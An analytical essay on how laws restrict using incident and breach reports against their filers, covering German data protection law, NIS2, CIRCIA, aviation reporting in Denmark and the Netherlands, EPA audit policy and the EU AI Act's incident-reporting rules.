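The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an organization 72 hours to notify the authorities of most personal data breaches. The organization must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The regulation has no rule against using these notices as evidence, but Germany added one in its *Federal Data Protection Act* (2017).

Section 42(4) of that act covers criminal proceedings and section 43(4) covers proceedings for administrative fines. In activeMind.legal's translation, section 43(4) lets the authorities use a notice against whoever had to file it, or against that person's close relatives, "only with the consent of the person required to provide a notification". The text does not exclude companies, which usually bear the duty to notify, although the reference to relatives suggests that the drafters had individuals in mind.

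The only exception is consent. Without it, the authorities may not use a hotel chain's notice to fine the chain, even if it knowingly left guests' passport numbers unprotected to save money. The EU aviation regulation, by contrast, withdraws protection for wilful misconduct. The chain's computer technician had no duty to notify, so the wording does not cover him, and prosecutors could apparently use the chain's notice against him.

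A protected notice does not prevent a fine based on other evidence. In 2018, hackers stole the passwords and e-mail addresses of about 330,000 users of Knuddels, a German chat site. Knuddels reported the theft, and the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg fined it €20,000. Someone had also offered the stolen data on a file-sharing site, so the notice was not the only evidence of the breach. The fine was low because Knuddels had cooperated.

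### Cyberattacks

The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport and health, gives weaker protection. An organization must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Under Article 23, "the mere act of notification shall not subject the notifying entity to increased liability". This is little more than a rule that reporting is not an admission of liability. A regulator may not treat a hospital as more culpable because it reported an attack, but if the report shows that the hospital had ignored a software update for a year, the directive does not stop the regulator from fining it for that.

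A ransomware attack on a German hospital can require both a NIS2 report and a GDPR notice. If cybersecurity officials find a violation that could involve a breach of personal data, NIS2 requires them to inform the data protection authority. That authority could then learn the same facts from a document that section 43(4) does not mention.

China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since 1 November 2025, allow officials to reduce penalties for operators that report incidents, but do not limit the use of those reports as evidence. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious incidents within an hour. Officials may reduce or waive an operator's liability if it had taken reasonable precautions, reported as required and followed its emergency plan to limit the damage. They must punish it more severely if it reported late or concealed the incident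 and major harm resulted. These rules give an operator with good security a reason to report. An operator that neglected its security has less reason, because it cannot show that it took reasonable precautions and officials may use everything it tells them against it.

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency", meaning the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to regulate the company that reported it, including through enforcement action. The bar does not apply to a government body that expressly accepts these reports in place of the ones it requires itself. The duty to report begins only when a final rule takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for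 the final version and moved its target to May 2026.

| Law | Whom it protects | What it bars | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act | A natural person in charge of the ship or facility | Using the spill notice against that person in a criminal case | Prosecution for perjury or a false statement; civil penalties; use against companies |
| Superfund law | The person in charge, including a company | Using the notice, or information obtained by exploiting it, in a criminal case | Prosecution for perjury or a false statement; civil penalties; clean-up costs |
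| Consumer Product Safety Act | The person or company that reports | Basing a prosecution under 15 U.S.C. 1264 on a report of certain rule breaches | Prosecution for offences involving intent to defraud or mislead; civil penalties; use of defect reports |
| German Federal Data Protection Act | Whoever had to notify, and close relatives | Using the notice in criminal or administrative fine proceedings | Use with consent; corrective orders |
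| NIS2 Directive | The organization that notifies | Increasing liability because of the mere act of notifying | Fines based on what the report contains |
| China's 2025 measures | An operator that took precautions, reported and limited the damage | Nothing, but officials may reduce or waive liability | Full use of the report |
| CIRCIA | The company that reports | Regulation or enforcement using information obtained solely from the report | Use by government bodies that accept these reports in place of their own |

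### Whether Germany may protect companies from GDPR fines

Of the rules in the table, the German one protects companies the most, because it covers fines as well as criminal cases. It may also conflict with EU law, which overrides conflicting national law. An expert opinion on the draft act for the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, had a chapter on whether German data protection authorities could decline to apply the act for that reason.

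Berlin's data protection authority, the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit (2026), has argued that an almost identical ban in Berlin's own data protection law violates EU law, at least for companies. The law says that officials may not "use" the notice, which the authority takes to mean that they can't follow it up as a lead, rely on it to open a case, or use it as evidence. The authority in Hesse reads its state's version less strictly. It would use a notice if it could have discovered the same facts through an inspection or a complaint, which resembles the reasoning that restored Hazelwood's conviction.

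The Berlin authority argues from *Orkem* that companies have no right to withhold facts, and that a breach notice contains only facts, so their right against self-incrimination does not require the ban. It also argues that the GDPR has no clause letting member states create such a ban, and that they may not weaken a regulation meant to work the same way throughout the EU. It found no other member state with a similar ban, and it cites a GDPR recital under which a notice may lead the authorities to intervene.

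Germany's legislators relied on Article 83(8) of the GDPR, which makes the power to fine subject to "appropriate procedural safeguards" under EU and national law. A rule on evidence fits that description reasonably well. German law also traditionally pairs a duty to disclose with a limit on how the information can be used. For example, a bankrupt must reveal even his crimes to the insolvency court, but prosecutors may not use what he says without his consent. The recital's reference to intervention could also mean an order to fix the security hole rather than a fine.

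The GDPR's rules on fines favour the Berlin position more than the recital does. Article 83(2) requires authorities deciding on a fine to consider whether the organization notified them of the violation. This implies that notifying them may reduce a fine but does not rule one out. Defenders of the German ban can answer that the two rules are compatible, because authorities can still impose a fine using independent evidence.

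The EU's highest court addressed a related issue in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about a German property company. It held that member states may regulate the procedure for GDPR fines but may not add substantive conditions, such as requiring that the violation first be attributed to an identified person. Germany's ban on using notices looks procedural, which supports its validity. But if a company's notice is the only evidence of its violation, the ban prevents the fine, and a court could decide that this exceeds what member states may do.

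The Berlin authority probably has the better argument when the reporter is a large company. The German constitution also gives such companies little protection, because the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1997 that legal persons have no constitutional right against self-incrimination.

The argument is much weaker for individuals, and the authority's proposal does not clearly separate them from organizations. It would keep the ban only for those that are not "undertakings" under EU competition law, a term that covers anyone engaged in economic activity, whatever their legal form. Berlin's law mainly concerns public bodies, so the change would mostly affect organizations such as city hospitals and transport operators. If the federal parliament copied it, a self-employed doctor who reported the theft of her patients' files would also lose her statutory protection, although she is a natural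 person with a strong claim to the right to silence recognized in *DB v Consob*.

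## Do these protections bring in more reports and improve safety?

Protecting people from punishment probably brings in more reports. It is harder to establish whether this improves safety, because the best-known aviation figures are counts of reports, not accidents. In economic theory, a company can be better off staying silent even when the penalty for silence is as large as the penalty for the event.

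### When a voluntary report pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much an authority should charge someone who admits a violation. If a company that breaks a rule has a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined $1 million, staying silent costs it $100,000 on average. Reporting is slightly cheaper if the authority charges companies that report themselves just under $100,000.

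A discount of 90 percent hardly weakens deterrence. Without the discount, a company that cared only about money would break the rule if doing so was worth at least $100,000 to it. The discount lowers that threshold by only a few dollars. Kaplow and Shavell show that the result also holds for accidents that a company can make less likely but cannot rule out, such as a chemical leak.

The authority benefits because it no longer has to inspect companies that report themselves. Suppose it oversees 1,000 factories, of which 200 break the rule, and inspects a tenth of them at $5,000 each, for a total of $500,000. If the 200 violators report themselves, the authority can inspect a tenth of the other 800 for $400,000, and a factory that stays silent still faces the same 10 percent chance of inspection. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they face a known penalty instead of an uncertain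 one. Kaplow and Shavell mention only in a footnote that an early report of a toxic spill may help to limit the damage, although this is usually the main reason a safety regulator wants the report.

The right discount depends on the chance of detection. If that chance is 10 percent, the discount should be 90 percent of the fine, but at 50 percent it should be half. Someone who confesses after the police have gathered strong evidence should get a very small discount. The FAA applies similar logic when it rejects a disclosure that an airline makes because an inspection is imminent.

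The model does not support waiving the entire fine for companies that report. If reporting cancelled the fine, a company could break a rule on purpose, report it and keep the profit. Aviation programs try to prevent this by excluding intentional violations. But a full waiver also gives companies less reason to spend money on preventing accidental violations, for instance by hiring a second inspector for the night shift.

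How much deterrence these protections remove depends on who the reporter is. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden University, argues in *Drawing the Line* that there is no evidence that the threat of prosecution makes aviation professionals more careful. He was writing when the Netherlands was preparing new rules on aviation reporting. A controller who confuses two call signs does not do so by choice, and most controllers already hold themselves to a high standard. Hudson accepts that punishment might deter people who cut corners for their own convenience. A company is easier to deter, because it decides how many people to hire and how long to train them, and an expected fine can change those decisions. Waiving the fine therefore probably weakens deterrence more when the reporter is an airline than when it is a controller.

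### When the law requires the report

A duty to report adds a penalty for silence, so the calculation needs two more quantities. Let

- S be the penalty for the event;
- N be the penalty for not reporting it;
- p be the chance that the authority discovers the event without a report;
- r be the chance that a report leads to the penalty S.

Silence costs p(S + N) on average, because an authority that discovers the event can impose both penalties. Reporting costs rS. Reporting therefore pays when

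rS < p(S + N).

Suppose the penalties for a violation and for failing to report it are $1 million each, and an unreported violation has a 10 percent chance of being discovered. Staying silent then costs a company $200,000 on average, so reporting costs less only if the chance of being penalized after a report is below 20 percent. If the authority may use the report freely, that chance will usually be much higher, because the company has described its own violation. At 90 percent, reporting costs $900,000 on average, and a company that cares only about money will stay silent and break a second law.

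Legislators could respond by raising N, the penalty for silence, but at an r of 90 percent it would have to exceed $8 million, eight times the penalty for the event the company is hiding. They could instead lower r by limiting how the authority may use the report. In the table, silence always costs $200,000. The 90 and 40 percent figures are only illustrations.

| Protection | Chance that reporting leads to the penalty | Average cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
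|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | $900,000 | Silence |
| Use immunity | 40% | $400,000 | Silence |
| Derivative-use immunity | Just over 10% | Just over $100,000 | Reporting |
| Sanction waiver | 0% | $0 | Reporting |

Use immunity fails in this example because the report still tells inspectors where to look. A bar that also covers evidence found through the report lowers r towards p, since the authority can then punish the company only with evidence it would have found anyway. It will rarely lower r all the way to p, because an authority that has read the report knows which company deserves attention, and a court may wrongly accept evidence as independent. But with S and N equal, reporting is still in the company's interest as long as r is less than twice p, which leaves some room for mistakes.

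If r fell all the way to p, any penalty for silence would be enough to make reporting the better choice. The company would run the same risk of paying S either way, and silence would add the risk of paying N. In a voluntary system, N is zero, so even a perfect bar makes reporting no better than silence. This may be why the FAA also offers pilots who write to NASA a waiver of the penalty.

Derivative-use immunity weakens deterrence somewhat. The company in the example reports and expects to pay about $100,000, whereas without the immunity it would stay silent and expect to pay $200,000. In theory the authority could do better with Kaplow and Shavell's method, by charging just under $200,000 to every company that reports. But the authority would have to know p, which depends on how many violations it has failed to find. If p is really 3 percent, a silent company expects to pay only $60,000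 and won't report if it would be charged almost $200,000. The immunity works better when the authority doesn't know p, because when the authority is bad at finding violations by itself, the risk to a company that reports falls too.

### What the calculation leaves out

Companies worry about damages and lost customers as well as regulators. Suppose a report becomes public and causes such losses, while a company that stays silent suffers the same loss only if the authority discovers the event. Even if r is as low as p, the company in the example will stay silent if that loss exceeds about $111,000. A law that restrains only the regulator cannot fix this, but keeping reports confidential might.

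The calculation also uses the true value of r, whereas people act on the value they expect. New Zealand's rules barred the authorities from using information from mandatory aviation reports to prosecute the people who supplied it, except in special cases such as false statements or "unnecessary danger". Yet the country's aviation regulator told GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists, that many people hesitated to report. It blamed other parts of the law that made carelessness an offence, and wanted parliament to raise the threshold to recklessness.

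Immunity cannot remove some of the reasons individuals do not report problems. Hudson lists embarrassment, reluctance to get a colleague or boss into trouble, and the belief that nobody will do anything about the problem.

A company may also avoid finding out that it has anything to report. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, describe how an expensive review of the Coors Brewing Company's operations in Golden, Colorado, found that beer spilled during production was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this, and the state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about otherwise.

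In their model, a company would respond to this by investigating less, because an internal investigation leaves documents and witnesses. These make the regulator more likely to discover any problem the company finds but does not fix. In one example, the chance of detection is 30 percent if the company has investigated and 15 percent if it has not.

Suppose a factory has a leak that will do $300,000 of harm, but nobody knows where it is. The regulator sets the fine at $1 million. If the factory finds the leak and doesn't repair it, it has a 30% chance of being fined, so it expects to pay $300,000, the full cost of the harm. If it never looks, the chance is 15%, and it expects to pay $150,000. Finding the leak costs $80,000 and repairing it costs another $100,000. The total of $180,000 is less than the harm, so the work is worthwhile for society, but the factory expects to save $30,000 by not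 looking. The investigation might also uncover something too expensive to repair, and the factory would then have doubled its chance of being fined for it.

A duty to report can make this worse. Under EU aviation law and the Clean Water Act, the duty begins when the reporter knows of the event, so a company that never looks has nothing to report and cannot owe N. In the earlier example, that company risks an average of $100,000, while one that finds the problem and stays silent risks $200,000. Raising the penalty for silence widens that gap. A bar on using the report and its leads almost closes the gap, because a company that looks and reports then also risks about $100,000, although it still has to pay for the search.

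Pfaff and Sanchirico's preferred remedy is to fine companies more if they did not investigate. Since regulators can seldom see how hard a company looked, they propose using clues. One clue is how the regulator found the violation. If it relied on a revealing internal document, the company had probably investigated and should pay less. In their example, a fine of eight times the harm without such a document and one and a third times the harm with one makes the average fine equal to the harm in both cases. (Their text has "one-third", but their own probabilities require one and a third.)

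### More reports

The most impressive figures come from Denmark. In 2000 the head of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on television why his members did not report mistakes, and a parliamentary committee asked to hear more. A law that took effect in August 2001 made reporting compulsory for pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, and kept the reports confidential. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, anyone who reported an event within 72 hours could not be prosecuted or disciplined over it, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. Employers could still retrain controllers or remove them from duty for safety reasons.

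Danish controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E. This makes the law look about 65 times better than it was. Before the law, controllers reported only losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Afterwards they also had to report events such as equipment failures and pilots departing from their clearances. Losses of separation alone rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, roughly a threefold increase. (Hudson dates the higher figure to two years after the law rather than one.)

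Before the law, pilots already had a reporting system, but it didn't protect them from prosecution or the press. Their reports rose by more than 75 percent after the law, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to an international conference.

A threefold increase is still large, but protection was only part of what changed. In the model's terms, Denmark raised N and lowered r at the same time. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, also wrote to every controller, held extensive briefings, set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, and began telling people what had come of their reports. Any of these could have encouraged reporting. The figures have no comparison group, and aircraft may actually have come too close more often. The Danish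 experience is good evidence that the whole package works, but much weaker evidence that immunity works by itself.

The Netherlands is the opposite case. On 10 December 1998, a Delta Boeing 767 was accelerating for take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. They stopped in time. A trainee controller had cleared them for take-off because he thought the 747 had finished crossing. His coach was also working as the tower's supervisor, the assistant controller had no ground radar screen, and the buttons for the runway stop lights had ambiguous labels. The air traffic service's own investigators made 23 recommendations, all about working arrangements and equipment like these rather than the individuals.

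A prosecutor charged all three with endangering people or property. According to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, a judge acquitted the assistant in August 2001 and sentenced the other two to fines of about $450 or 20 days in jail. In September 2002, an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment. During the years of proceedings, the number of incident reports from controllers fell by half. "We are still suffering because of it," the head of the Dutch air traffic service told Moxon, a journalist at Flight International.

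The fall in reports is striking because the punishments were so small. Seeing controllers spend years as defendants was apparently enough to frighten their colleagues. But the 50 percent figure comes from the controllers' employer, which wanted more protection for its staff, and it usually appears without the number of reports behind it. The timing is also unclear, because LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic service, dates the fall to after the convictions in 2002, while SKYbrary spreads it over the whole case. Improvements to the tower could explain some of the decline, though they are unlikely to have halved the number of incidents so quickly. LVNL describes the case as one of the only reported examples of its kind among air traffic services.

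The Dutch figures also concern fear of prosecution in general, not just fear that prosecutors will use a report. The Delta pilots had seen the 747, so the authorities did not need a controller's report to learn of the event. A rule that protects people only when the state learns of an event through a report might not have stopped this case.

The Netherlands later introduced such a rule and went further. Since 2007, prosecutors have needed a judge's permission to obtain data from the internal safety investigation that an airline or air traffic service conducts after a mandatory report. They may not use a report as evidence in a criminal case against the person who wrote it, though they may use it against others. Prosecutors and the industry meet four times a year to discuss which cases might involve gross negligence, and LVNL tells the prosecutor about serious events directly. LVNL says that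 there were no prosecutions in commercial aviation for more than ten years and that its reporting culture is now excellent, but it gives no figures for the recovery.

Both of these cases are about individuals. Most of the evidence on companies comes from American environmental law. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy, which reduces fines for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Under the original terms, a company had 10 days to disclose a violation and 60 days to correct it. If the company had found the violation through a systematic audit, the EPA waived all of the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. Otherwise it waived 75 percent of that part.

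*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit the model, since enforcement makes p seem higher and immunity lowers r.

By contrast, *Corporate self-policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy in the two years from October 1998 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used it but had been caught breaking environmental law. The choice of comparison group may explain the result, because companies caught breaking the law have probably had more inspections than most, which would make an effect of inspections harder to see.

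### Better information

Denmark's aviation regulator learned about specific hazards from the reports it received, which an increase in reports doesn't guarantee. The authorities received 3,617 aviation reports in 2002, and their analysis found many cases in which an aircraft or vehicle might have entered a runway by mistake. The regulator and the companies that run air traffic control and airports acted on this finding. Naviair, which runs air traffic control, also noticed that many dangerous situations arose because pilots and controllers misunderstood each other, so it began meeting the airlines' safety officers twice a year.

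These discoveries are useful, but the people who ran the system chose which ones to present, so the examples do not show whether the average report became more candid or detailed. A controller who reports a radar fault is not admitting a mistake, so a large increase in such reports would be weak evidence that immunity makes people more honest about their own mistakes.

Reports can also give a distorted picture of what is dangerous. Hudson describes a 1990 study by Trommelen that compared the causes of reported near misses and actual accidents at a petrochemical company. The near-miss reports focused more on equipment and design and less on organizational problems and conflicting goals. Employees seemed to report what they thought the company could fix. If so, a manager who ranked dangers by the number of reports would improve equipment but overlook organizational problems such as an understaffed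 night shift. Protecting employees from punishment would not correct this bias, because fear of punishment did not cause it.

Companies can be selective for more strategic reasons. Pfaff and Sanchirico warned that a company might disclose small violations, and pay small fines, to keep the regulator away from large ones. Two years later, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) compared violations disclosed under the Audit Policy with those the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, more likely to involve a failure to file a report and less likely to involve actual emissions. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* found the same tendency.

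This fits the suspicion that companies were hiding their worst violations, but does not prove it. The Audit Policy excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm, which ruled out many of the worst cases. Careful companies may also have had mostly paperwork problems to find. In either case, the number of disclosures was a poor measure of how much the EPA had learned about pollution.

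### Fewer accidents

A report prevents an accident only if someone understands it and corrects the danger in time. The warnings before the crash of Flight 514 and Southwest's disclosure of its missed inspections show that a report alone may change little. Hudson, however, gives an example of what can happen when errors go unreported. A Singapore Airlines crew took off from the wrong runway in Taipei. Another crew had made the same error the previous evening, and it had happened before then too, but nobody had told the airport, and Singapore Airlines did not know.

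The effect of these protections on safety is hard to measure in aviation because fatal airline accidents are so rare. A country the size of Denmark may go years without one, whatever its reporting law. Neither the Danish nor the Dutch figures measure accidents. The Danish figures do count losses of separation, but that count came from the reports themselves, so better reporting makes flying look more dangerous. A count from automatic radar alerts would be much more informative because it does not depend on people's willingness to report.

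Pollution is easier to study because thousands of sites produce it every year. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance. In an earlier version (2008), they found fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals after disclosure, but only at sites with clean records. Counting abnormal releases comes closer to measuring accidents than anything in the aviation figures.

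The cause of the improvement is still uncertain. A company that decides to clean up may hire a new environmental manager, who both discloses old violations and prevents new ones, so the improvement might have happened without any promise of lower fines. The measure of compliance may also overstate the improvement, because Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that had disclosed, and officials who visit a site less often will find fewer violations there. That objection applies less to the result on toxic releases.

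Supervision also seems to matter after disclosure. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a study by Short of hundreds of industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act. Companies that committed to policing themselves complied better, but only under certain conditions, and watching them worked better than warning them. That fits the FAA's experience with Southwest.

The most useful evidence on how much protection to give comes from comparing American states. By 2000, 21 states had passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits out of legal proceedings, and some also offered immunity from penalties. Guerrero and Innes studied industries across the states from 1989 to 2003. They found that keeping audits out of legal proceedings and granting limited immunity tended to reduce both toxic pollution and government enforcement activity, while broader immunity increased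 pollution and led to more inspections.

Guerrero and Innes think the difference arises because modest protection makes a company more willing to look for problems, while sweeping immunity gives it less reason to prevent them. Stafford reaches a related conclusion with a theoretical model in *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*. When regulators reward self-policing with more lenient enforcement later, companies find, fix and disclose more of their accidental violations. But under plausible conditions, they may also use self-policing as a substitute for obeying the law.

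States did not adopt their laws at random. A state with powerful polluting industries might both grant broad immunity and have rising pollution, and a statistical study can only partly correct for that. The result also concerns companies and should not be applied directly to a controller or a mechanic, who has much less to gain from carelessness. Angelucci and Han point out that schemes for corporate crime usually reward the company for reporting and often protect the employees involved as well, but schemes that protect employees in return for reporting are rare.

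## Do European AI rules limit how incident reports may be used?

The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, and it lets the authorities that receive the reports fine those companies. The Act contains no general use restriction. It does not even have a clause like the one in the NIS2 Directive, under which notifying does not by itself increase liability. A company that reports its own violation may pay a smaller fine, and a few provisions limit which other laws the authorities can enforce with its information. But an authority may open an investigation because of a report and use the report as evidence.

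The EU AI Act creates two main reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants or emergency calls and those that serve as safety components in products such as lifts. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm.

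A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A near miss does not qualify, so the Act does not compel the reports that aviation has found most useful.

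### The dates now in force

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and was the first set of amendments to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 55 reports on general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
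| The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 73 reports on high-risk systems, formally | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for sensitive uses, such as hiring and emergency calls | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 73, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until the last two dates in this timetable. Until then, providers have no systems to report on under Article 73.

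Some systems will be exempt from the duty for longer. The Act covers a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only once the company significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

### From a death to a fine

Suppose a company sells software that listens to emergency calls and ranks them by urgency. In January 2028, a new version gives low urgency to a call from a man having a heart attack, and he dies before an ambulance arrives. The company discovers that it released this version without testing it on callers with strong regional accents like his. Assume failing to run this test violated the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

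Because someone died, the company must report the incident as soon as it suspects that its software was a cause, and no later than 10 days after either the company or the emergency service learns of the incident. The deadline is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for most other serious incidents. The company may send an incomplete report first.

The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the man died. Within seven days, the authority must take appropriate measures under EU product safety law, which can include having the software withdrawn. These measures are remedial and would make sense even if the company had done nothing wrong.

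The company must then investigate, assess the risk, correct the problem and cooperate with the authority. It must tell the authority before altering the software in a way that could obscure the cause of the failure. The most damaging facts may therefore reach the authority after the first report, once the company has worked out what went wrong.

The authority can use all of this to punish the company. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), market surveillance authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. The European Commission's *Article 73*, an annotated copy of the amended text, contains no limit on what the authority may do with a report and does not require the officials who read reports to keep them from colleagues who handle fines. American pilots distrusted this arrangement when the FAA first offered to collect their reports.

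Under EU law, the company can refuse to admit a violation but cannot withhold facts, and a statement such as "we did not test this version on regional accents" would be strong evidence against it.

Reports about fundamental rights are more awkward for a company because it is hard to file one without conceding that somebody probably broke the law. Suppose a hiring system ranks women below equally qualified men. This is a serious incident only if it leads to a breach of EU law, such as the ban on sex discrimination, though the company can blame the employer that used the system. After receiving the report, the market surveillance authority must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, which can request the company's documents if they need them for their own work.

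The penalty for not reporting an incident is less certain. Article 99 of the Act lists violations that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Article 73 is not on the list. Each member state must set penalties for other violations, so the fine for hiding the same death could be large in one country and small in another.

### When the AI Office receives the report

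The European Commission's AI Office supervises some high-risk systems itself, including many whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the Omnibus, providers of these systems report incidents to the AI Office, which promptly passes the relevant information to a national authority.

The Office may start an investigation when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance", and a candid incident report could easily provide them. It can fine a company for violating any applicable provision of the Act, including those not listed in Article 99, so it can punish a failure to report more predictably than some national authorities can. It can also close a case without a fine if the company offers binding commitments to comply. This helps a company willing to fix its software, but the Office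 does not have to accept the offer.

Two passages in the Omnibus restrict the use of information. One allows the Office to use what it collects under its supervisory powers "only for the purpose of this Regulation". That purpose includes fining companies that violate the AI Act, so a company still faces the penalty it is most likely to fear. The limit could also be hard to apply to an incident report, because the duty to send one comes from a different article.

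The other passage, a recital in the Omnibus, concerns the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It allows information obtained under either that law or the AI Act to be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If a social network reported that its chatbot had encouraged a user to harm himself, the Commission could fine the network under the AI Act but would need its consent to use the report in a case under the Digital Services Act. This does restrict how reports may be used, although it appears in a recital and covers only those two laws.

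### Reports on general-purpose models

Suppose attackers get past the safeguards of a general-purpose model and use it to shut down a regional electricity grid. The developer discovers that it had removed a filter a month earlier because the filter slowed the model. *Article 55* requires the developer to report the incident to the AI Office "without undue delay". The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and removing the filter may have violated that duty.

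The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that most of the relevant developers have signed, gives a developer two days to make an initial report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Later reports should include an analysis of the root cause, including any failure or circumvention of the developer's safeguards. The Commission has also published a reporting template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

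The root-cause analysis is probably the most useful part of the report for other developers, but it is also the part most likely to prove a violation, and the report goes to part of the institution that can impose the fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A negligent violation is enough for a fine, whereas the EU's aviation regulation protects people who make merely careless mistakes.

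The procedural rules do not protect the reporter either. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials use their investigative powers before they open formal proceedings. In urgent cases, they can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the evidence at first sight shows a violation. Keeping a model off the market could cost a developer that earns most of its money from it far more than the fine.

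The Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and the developer can read the evidence. The rules limit how people may use documents they obtain from the Commission's file, but this limit does not apply to the Commission, which may use any information "necessary to prove an infringement".

A report can also expose a developer to a fine for years. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the violation to impose a fine, but each request for information restarts the period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. A developer that describes the missing filter in December 2026 could still be waiting in the 2030s to learn whether the Commission will fine it.

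Article 55 makes the information subject to the Act's confidentiality rules. These rules help keep the developer's trade secrets from competitors, but they do not stop the Commission from acting on what it reads.

In practice, a fine is unlikely to be the first response. The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues with developers as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its enforcement powers when these are not enough. This approach resembles the FAA's preference for correcting honest mistakes, but it is only a policy, which the Commission can change without amending the law.

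Events in 2026 have begun to test that policy. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questioned whether the Act had required a report that OpenAI sent to the Commission. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the Commission's response to incidents at AI companies as the first test of its powers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

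The Act would not stop the Commission from basing such questions on a company's own report, even one the company did not have to file. Voluntary reports do not get the kind of protection that American aviation programs offer. If a developer's lawyers doubt that an incident meets the definition, their safest advice may therefore be not to report it.

### Credit for owning up

Article 99 comes closest to rewarding a report. Authorities that set fines under it must consider how they learned of the violation, "in particular whether, and if so to what extent, the operator notified the infringement" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*). At best this is a penalty reduction, the second-weakest form of protection in the table at the start. The reduction is not a fixed amount, so the company that sells the call-ranking software cannot calculate in advance how much a report would reduce its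 fine.

The AI Act gives companies credit for notifying authorities of an infringement, but Article 73 requires them to report incidents, so the credit may not help them. A company that reports a death but denies breaking any rule has not clearly notified authorities of an infringement, while a company that admits a violation to get the credit gives them proof of it. The GDPR contains a similar provision, and the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national data protection authorities, advises them to treat legally required notifications as neutral. If AI authorities take the same view, only companies that report more than the law requires will benefit.

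Developers of general-purpose models have an even weaker claim to credit for reporting a violation. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation and any commitments the developer has made, including under a code of practice. It does not mention whether the developer reported the violation. The Commission could still give credit for reporting under the general principle of proportionality, but a developer could not cite a rule that requires it.

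A member state could try to ban its own authorities from using AI incident reports to punish those who file them. Article 99 of the AI Act makes the authorities' power to fine subject to "appropriate procedural safeguards", and Germany relied on the same words in the GDPR for its ban on using data breach notices this way. A ban for AI incident reports would face the same objection that it weakens EU law, and it would not bind the AI Office.

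### Shelter in a sandbox

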